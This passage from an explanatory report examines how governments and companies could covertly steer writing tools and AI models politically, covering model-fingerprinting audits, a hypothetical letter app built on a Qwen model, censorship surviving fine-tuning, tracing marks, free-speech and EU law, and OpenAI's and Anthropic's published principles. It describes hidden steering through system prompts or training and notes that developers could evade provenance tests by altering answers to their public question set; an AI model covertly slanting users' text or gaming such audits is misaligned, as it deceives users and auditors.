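| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | 210 pairs | All 69 related pairs found |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Part of the weights | 15 models | Correct parent for all 13 derived models, no false alarms |

These results are not directly comparable because each test used different models. However, *Stemma* compared four older tests on its own collection, and they found only 7% to 19% of related pairs at the same false-alarm rate. The four included the test by Nikolić and colleagues and LLMPrint. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) had reported that LLMPrint produced almost no false alarms across about 700 suspect models.

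Much of the difference comes from the extra formatting that chat products wrap around a user's text. When Zhang and colleagues removed this formatting, the test by Nikolić and colleagues ranked related pairs above unrelated ones 98.8% of the time, slightly better than *Stemma* at 96.5%. Writing apps normally add the formatting and don't let users turn it off, so the weaker results are probably closer to what an auditor would get.

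Even a 1% false-alarm rate is too high for checking large numbers of apps. Suppose 5 of 1,000 writing apps secretly use a particular model. A test with *Stemma*'s accuracy would find about four of them and wrongly flag about ten others. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation on their scores alone. They also assume that the developer hasn't tried to defeat the test, for example by changing the model's answers to the public question set that the test uses.

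A dispute over two Chinese companies' models shows why the comparison with unrelated models matters. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, that number meant little without knowing that unrelated pairs usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

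Finding that two models are related doesn't establish which was copied from the other. *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) describes a method that detects shared origins but struggles to arrange models in a family tree. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, identifying a set of likely relatives with a limit on how often the set will be wrong.

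A larger weakness of the weight tests is that they don't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers without copying any weights. Zhu and colleagues count such models as independent. A company could therefore pass on a model's political tendencies through its answers without a comparison of weights revealing the connection.

### A writing app on a borrowed model

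A hypothetical company makes an app for polishing business letters. It downloads a Qwen model from Alibaba, fine-tunes it on 20,000 letters, compresses it to save money, and adds a system prompt and a word filter. A complete record would contain Alibaba's signature on the original model, a description of the letters, hashes of the fine-tuned and compressed versions, the prompt, the filter, and the date of every change. The app's servers would use attestation to prove that they run the latest listed version.

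Suppose the app starts changing "protest" to "gathering" in March. The record shows that the company has edited the prompt since February but has not changed the weights or filter. An auditor can read the new prompt and run both versions on the same letters. Without the record, the auditor would have to check every part of the system and might not learn that the model came from Alibaba.

Suppose instead that Alibaba had trained the original to prefer "gathering". Every signature would still be valid, because a signature can be applied to any files, whatever they contain. The signatures would confirm that the company had received the biased model intact. A government could also order the company to sign a steered version and add it to the log, and all the checks would pass. Outsiders could see that a new version existed, but they would need to test it to find the steering.

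The case closely resembles that of Composer 2, a model from the coding tool Cursor. Composer 2 was reportedly built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

### Whether steering survives further training

The company's fine-tuning might weaken Alibaba's political rules or leave them untouched. Published tests show that both can happen.

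Retraining a model to remove censorship can work very well, as it did for Perplexity's version of DeepSeek-R1. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that, after compression, a smaller Perplexity model that had also resisted censorship again began refusing requests in line with the Chinese Communist Party's position. Developers routinely compress models, so they should repeat political tests on the version they release.

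Training on other subjects can help too, as Casademunt and colleagues found when they trained a small Qwen model on honest answers. Training on business letters might help much less, since they don't teach a model to answer candidly. There seems to be no published test of how ordinary commercial fine-tuning changes a writing assistant's edits to political drafts.

DeepSeek used distillation to make the small model that seemed almost uncensored in English but wrote propaganda in Chinese. It trained one of Alibaba's models on R1's answers, so the slant could have come from either company. A test of the model's weights would identify only Alibaba's contribution.

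### The House report on Chinese models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), published in The Record, reports that the chairs found both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customise and effective. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that developers can adapt and rename a model, then pass it on in other products that retain the original's training and behaviour without disclosing its origin.

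Airbnb uses customised Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests, hosts and an AI assistant, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how common these models are.

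The chairs made 12 recommendations, including a standard for establishing where models come from, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and support an American open-weight alternative.

Component lists would help people who use writing tools, whatever they think of China. The warning about inherited behaviour is reasonable but too broad, because the retraining experiments show that developers can remove at least some of it. The investigation focused on security and economic dependence. It doesn't show that Airbnb's or DoorDash's models steered anyone's political writing, and summarising complaints about holiday flats rarely involves political topics.

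There is a good case for keeping Chinese open-weight models available. Running them on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China, as the committees acknowledge. Researchers can inspect the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can retrain them, neither of which is possible with a closed American model. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) presents the problem partly as a lack of affordable American open-weight models. Banning the Chinese models before good replacements exist would leave small developers more dependent on a few closed services.

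Banning models by country of origin would also be a poor way to ensure neutrality. American models have picked up some slant from Chinese state media, and an American government could press an American company to add the government's own slant. If officials decide which models companies may use, they gain influence over writing tools. That risk is small when the rule covers only federal contractors and power grids, but it grows if the rule extends to ordinary software.

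Congress has considered a milder approach. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, leaving users to decide.

### Marks that identify the writer

None of these techniques needs to record who wrote a text, but a mark in the text itself can. The mark can be very small, because 33 binary digits are enough to give everyone on Earth a different number (2³³ is about 8.6 billion).

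North Korea's Red Star operating system was built to trace files. *Lifting the Fog on Red Star OS* (2015), a talk by the German security researchers Grunow and Schiess, describes version 3.0. The system adds the serial number of the computer's hard disk, in encrypted form, to files such as Word documents and pictures. It can do this when someone plugs in a USB stick, even if nobody opens the file. When a marked picture reaches another Red Star computer, that computer can add its own number. Officials who seize the picture could work out which computers it had passed through and question their owners. The marks don't show whether a person or an AI model made the file.

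China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are meant to tell people when AI has generated a text, picture or recording, which can protect them from fraud and fake news. Providers must add a visible label in many cases. They must also add information to the file's metadata, including the provider's name or code and a number for the content.

The rules don't require the user's name in the label. But a provider that records which account received each numbered file can find the user, and the police can ask it to do so. The rules also let users request a copy without the visible label, but the provider must then keep records about the recipient for at least six months. A person who wants to share an AI-edited leaflet without a label may therefore be easier to trace than one who accepts the label.

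Copying text into another program usually removes its metadata, but not a mark hidden in the choice of words. A provider that only wants to disclose its use of AI could leave out the content number and label the text with just the model's name and version, which are the same for thousands of users.

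## Legal limits, company refusal and user choice

An audit may reveal that a government has steered a writing tool, but it can't make the government stop, though a court sometimes can. Where no court will act, writers depend on the company that makes the tool to refuse the government's demands, or on finding another tool.

### Free-speech law and official pressure

A US law that ordered Apple to remove "protest" from its keyboard suggestions because officials dislike protests would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. But officials can also pressure a company privately, which the Supreme Court addressed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

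Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she had threatened the insurance market Lloyd's with sanctions to make it cut ties with gun-promotion groups. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*, the justices held unanimously that Vullo could criticise the NRA but could not threaten companies she regulated in order to suppress its advocacy.

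Justice Sonia Sotomayor relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission had pressed distributors not to carry books it found objectionable. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* quotes the principle she took from it: "a government official cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly." The distributors are a good comparison for software companies because the commission pressured the businesses that carried the books instead of the people who wrote them.

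The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) explains that courts have to distinguish attempts to convince a company from attempts to coerce it. A senator who calls a keyboard's suggestions disgraceful is trying to convince the company, but a regulator who makes the same complaint while deciding whether to approve the company's merger may be coercing it, even without stating the threat.

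The ruling would be hard for an ordinary writer to use. The NRA sued in 2018, and six years later it had won only a decision that its allegations, if true, described a violation. A writer would also have to prove that officials caused the change to the writing tool. Less than a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a claim by social media users in *Murthy v. Missouri* because they could not adequately connect the platforms' decisions to officials' actions. Someone whose keyboard never suggests a word would have even less evidence. The company would have better evidence, but it might prefer to comply quietly.

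Free-speech law can also protect companies that steer their users. In 2014 a federal court in New York dismissed a lawsuit against Baidu by pro-democracy writers who said it left their work out of its US search results. The judge treated the results as Baidu's own protected speech. If courts view keyboard suggestions and AI edits the same way, which is untested, the First Amendment would stop the US government from ordering a filter but would protect a company that applied the Chinese government's filter to Americans.

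It is also unclear how *Vullo* applies to the 2025 order on "ideologically neutral" models. A government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to regulate what others buy. *Vullo* would matter more if officials threatened a company over the model it sells to the public.

### Human rights law

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, allows a state to restrict expression only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or certain public interests, such as national security. It allows no such restrictions on the right to hold opinions without interference.

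An order to remove "June Fourth" from a candidate list would very likely fail the test for restricting expression, since a date in a private message threatens nobody. Biased suggestions might also interfere with the right to hold opinions, because they can shift people's views without them noticing. But people influence one another's opinions all the time, and no international court seems to have decided how much hidden influence from software is too much.

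The closest rulings concern blocked websites. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated freedom of expression by blocking all of Google Sites, a web-hosting service, to stop access to one page. A court could use similar reasoning against a filter that removes harmless sentences along with banned ones.

Enforcement is the main problem. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. North Korea is a full party but still requires software that replaces people's words.

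### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose a European government secretly orders an AI assistant's provider to soften criticism of a minister. The hidden instruction looks deceptive, and the co-writing experiments suggest that most users wouldn't notice it. Significant harm is harder to prove, because one softened sentence does almost no harm. A court would have to add up small effects on millions of people, or accept that distorting an election debate counts as significant harm. A simple keyboard blocklist might not count as AI under the Act.

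The European Commission's guidelines favour a broad reading of the bans, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* quotes their aim of protecting people from becoming "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The phrase fits covert political steering fairly well, but the guidelines are not binding.

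The Act does not cover systems used for national security, and a government might try to use this exclusion. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wants the exclusion read narrowly. SAIG's *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken* adds that it applies only when national security is a system's exclusive purpose. A proofreading tool that people also use for job applications should therefore stay under the Act, whatever reason the government gives for its order. No court seems to have tested this, and the EU treaties leave national security largely to the member states.

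Authorities had not announced any enforcement of Article 5 by early 2026, and responsibility for enforcing it is split among many national bodies, according to an earlier post in the Future of Privacy Forum's series. A regulator may also be reluctant to act against its own government. But Paul, Weiss notes that affected people can ask national courts for an injunction themselves, although the Act gives them no express right to damages. This option may be the Act's most useful feature against political steering. The ban also applies to foreign products sold in the EU, so it could cover a Chinese assistant offered in France, but it doesn't protect writers in China.

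### Telling users what is missing

Google, Microsoft and Apple regularly publish figures on government requests to remove content or apps. EU law also requires many online services to report how many orders they receive from member states' authorities. Such figures work well for demands about a particular web page, but they would miss most of the Chinese system, in which companies choose the keywords themselves and could truthfully report receiving no orders about individual words.

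The EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services, which include cloud storage, to give users reasons when they restrict content. A European novelist locked out of a draft in the cloud would be entitled to an explanation. The rule doesn't cover suggestions that a writing tool withholds, because it applies only to content the user has supplied.

OpenAI goes further, at least in its written policy. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, requires a model to tell the user when it omits content for legal reasons, "specifying the type of information removed and the rationale for its removal". The model must also identify anything it adds because of a legal requirement. For example, it might tell a writer that it left out a paragraph about a protest because of local law. This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI can change it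 at any time.

From 2006 to 2010, Google's Chinese search site told users when it had removed results to comply with local law. A keyboard could do the same with a small mark on the candidate list showing that a suggestion had been removed. General warnings about bias did little in the co-writing experiments, but a notice about a particular omission gives the writer something to look for. Nobody seems to have tested whether such notices work better.

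A government that bans a word can also forbid companies from telling users that it has been blocked. OpenAI's promises of transparency also apply only to its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages but does not require developers who build on its models to keep the same promises, so a keyboard or word processor made by another company could omit the notice.

System prompts are another obvious thing to disclose. xAI publishes Grok's, and Anthropic publishes those for its Claude apps, but no general law seems to require this. OpenAI tells its models to keep them private by default. In one of its examples, a secret instruction bans the word "delve", and a user asks whether the model's instructions mention it. OpenAI's approved reply is "Sorry, I can't help with that", and the user would get the same reply if the banned word were "protest".

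OpenAI tells models not to apply instructions quietly in a way that would mislead the user, but it makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked confidential. A company or government that wanted to hide political steering would presumably mark its instructions confidential.

### Refusing, leaving or staying

In a country with independent courts, a company can refuse an order, sue, and keep selling its product while the case proceeds. It is usually better placed to sue than its users are, because it knows what officials said to it.

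In some countries, a company that refuses a government's demand can put its staff at risk. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a Russian opposition app that told people how to vote against the ruling party, reportedly after the authorities threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees. A company without an office in the country can refuse more safely, though the government can still block its product.

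In 2010, Google stopped filtering its Chinese search results and sent users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong, which China then increasingly blocked. Google no longer helped to censor searches, but this did not give people in mainland China an uncensored search engine.

The usual argument for staying in a country that censors writing tools is that a limited tool is better than none, and that local replacements may be worse. A foreign company might filter less than a local one, protect users' text better and tell them what it has withheld. OpenAI makes a version of this argument when it justifies obeying local law as a way to give everyone access to AI. The argument has some merit, because many people use writing tools for schoolwork, business and medical questions that censors don't care about.

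Foreign companies don't always filter less than domestic ones, as Bing's broad political rules in China show. A company that stays in a censored market has to build a filter, which can spread to other markets, as Bing's and Apple's did. Once the company earns much of its revenue in the censored market, refusing the next demand becomes more expensive.

Staying in a country that requires censorship seems defensible if the company can tell users what it withholds, avoid reporting them to the police and keep the filter out of other countries. It should use outside tests after every update to check that the filter hasn't spread, because Bing's omissions in the United States appear to have been accidental. The case for leaving is much stronger if the government forbids the notice and demands users' drafts, because the company would then be hiding the censorship and helping to find the people it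 targets.

### Published principles for AI models

A company can also write down in advance what its models should refuse to do. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new edition of the Spec organised around five values. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

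OpenAI's most relevant promise was already in the 2025 edition of its Model Spec, which says the company won't allow the use of its models for manipulation, "for undermining human autonomy, or eroding participation in civic processes". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared that edition with the newer one and found these "red lines" unchanged. Complying with an order to stop helping citizens write lawful petitions would seem to cross them.

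However, OpenAI also tells its models to obey local law unless this conflicts with the red lines. It is unclear what the company would do if a government made the petitions illegal. Mowshowitz notes that the new edition puts more emphasis on not violating applicable laws, which could make a model more cautious in countries with such bans.

OpenAI also bars its models from producing content "designed to manipulate the political views of specific individuals or demographic groups", but allows them to write persuasive text for a broad audience. The rule applies to both government ministries and protest movements. In one example, the model should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by playing on their economic worries.

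This rule covers what people ask a model to write, but hidden steering also affects people who only asked for a better sentence. Another rule bans a model from steering users towards "an agenda of its own" by concealing facts or omitting viewpoints, but a government's agenda passed on through a system prompt is arguably not the model's own. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* narrows this gap by committing the company not to intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages in ChatGPT.

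OpenAI's rule on editing is better for writers than China's standard. OpenAI tells models to translate, summarise and correct sensitive text that the user has supplied, even if they shouldn't write the same thing unprompted. The company reasons that the user already has the text, so correcting its grammar adds little risk. By that logic, an assistant should correct a typo in a sentence about June Fourth without changing the date.

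#### Should a model be able to refuse its maker?

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if "the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*).

OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command rather than choose which instructions to obey based on the company's idea of what is good for society. OpenAI believes that training models to choose in this way would make it a judge of morality on a very broad scale. This is a serious objection, since a model that refuses bad orders on its own judgement may also refuse good ones.

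Anthropic's approach offers some protection if a government takes control of the company, because officials could not simply tell Claude to write propaganda. But most attempts to steer people's writing wouldn't look like a grab for power. An instruction to use "gathering" rather than "protest" resembles an ordinary style rule, and Claude would probably follow it. A government that controlled the company could also make it retrain the model.

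The rules on honesty may therefore matter more for writing tools. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lets businesses that build on Claude restrict what it does, but not turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why. It also shouldn't deliberately give someone a worse result while implying that it is doing its best. An assistant that followed these rules could decline to polish a paragraph about a massacre, but it could not delete the paragraph without telling the user.

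Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". The company applies the constitution to its general-access models and says some specialised models don't fully fit it.

Neither company's models always behave as described. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and the Associated Press found that Claude was uneven in refusing requests about foreign leaders, despite Anthropic's principles.

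#### Promises that a company can rewrite

Critics of Anthropic's constitution mostly object that nobody outside the company can enforce it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces it and could change it tomorrow. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes it as a tool for training a model, not a source of legal liability, and recommends engaging more explicitly with human rights principles. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that the constitutional language risks obscuring who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it.

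These objections are strongest when a government does the steering. Officials who can make a company change its filter can probably make it change its principles too, but publishing the principles makes such a change easier to notice. Mowshowitz published his comparison of OpenAI's old and new editions five days after the new one came out. If OpenAI deleted its promise to tell users about legal omissions, someone would probably notice within a week, whereas a secret change to a classifier could go unnoticed for years.

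### Tools that the user controls

A writer can avoid many of these problems by using software that works offline. Rime, a free Chinese input method, runs on the user's device and stores its dictionaries as text files, so the user can add "June Fourth" if it is missing. Rime doesn't have to send keystrokes to a server, so it also avoids the leaks that Citizen Lab found in cloud keyboards.

Open-weight models offer similar independence for editing. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop:

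8,000,000,000 × 4 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 4,000,000,000 bytes

Small models run on a user's own computer edit less well than the best online ones, but the provider can't see the draft, add a system prompt or suddenly replace the model. The weights may still contain political rules from training. A writer can give the same draft to two models from different countries and check whether either has dropped or softened a claim. Commercial writing apps could make this easy by letting users choose the model.

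Governments can make alternatives to approved apps hard to get. Pre-installing an approved app, as Russia does with MAX, is much more effective when the government also blocks other apps, because pre-installation alone doesn't stop anyone from using them. North Korea's phones reject unapproved apps.

Governments can also control writing tools through app stores. In August 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect, Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese store. In April 2024 it removed WhatsApp and Threads on the Chinese government's orders. Most iPhone users have no other practical way to install an app, so one order to Apple can remove a tool for a whole country. Android phones and ordinary computers usually let people install software from other sources, which makes a ban much harder to enforce.

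An independent tool can keep censorship out of a draft, but it can't ensure that the message is delivered. If the writer pastes the sentence into WeChat, the server can still block it. In a country where police search phones, an unapproved keyboard may also attract suspicion, and that risk may outweigh the benefit of having a word that the approved keyboard leaves out.

### With and without independent courts

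| Measure | Where courts are independent | Where they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Free-speech and human rights law | Can overturn an order or threat if someone can prove it, often after years | Mostly useful for criticism from abroad |
| EU ban on manipulation | Users can seek an injunction, but its reach over political suggestions is untested | No help inside a state outside the EU |
| Disclosure duties | Courts can enforce them | The state can forbid disclosure, so leaks and outside tests matter more |
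| Company refusal | The company can sue and keep operating | The company may have to leave, and its local staff may be at risk |
| Published principles | Users can compare promises with behaviour | Local law or pressure can override them |
| Offline keyboards and local models | Work without a court's help | Work for drafting if people can get them and use them safely |

Even where courts work, they are slow. A provider can change a system prompt in minutes, and an election may be over long before a judge rules on the change. Offline tools help in the meantime, and are the only measure in the table that a writer can use without asking the company or the state for anything. But people have to get them before the government closes the app store or blocks the download site. A copy already on a laptop is much harder to take away, and its owner can pass it on with a USB stick.
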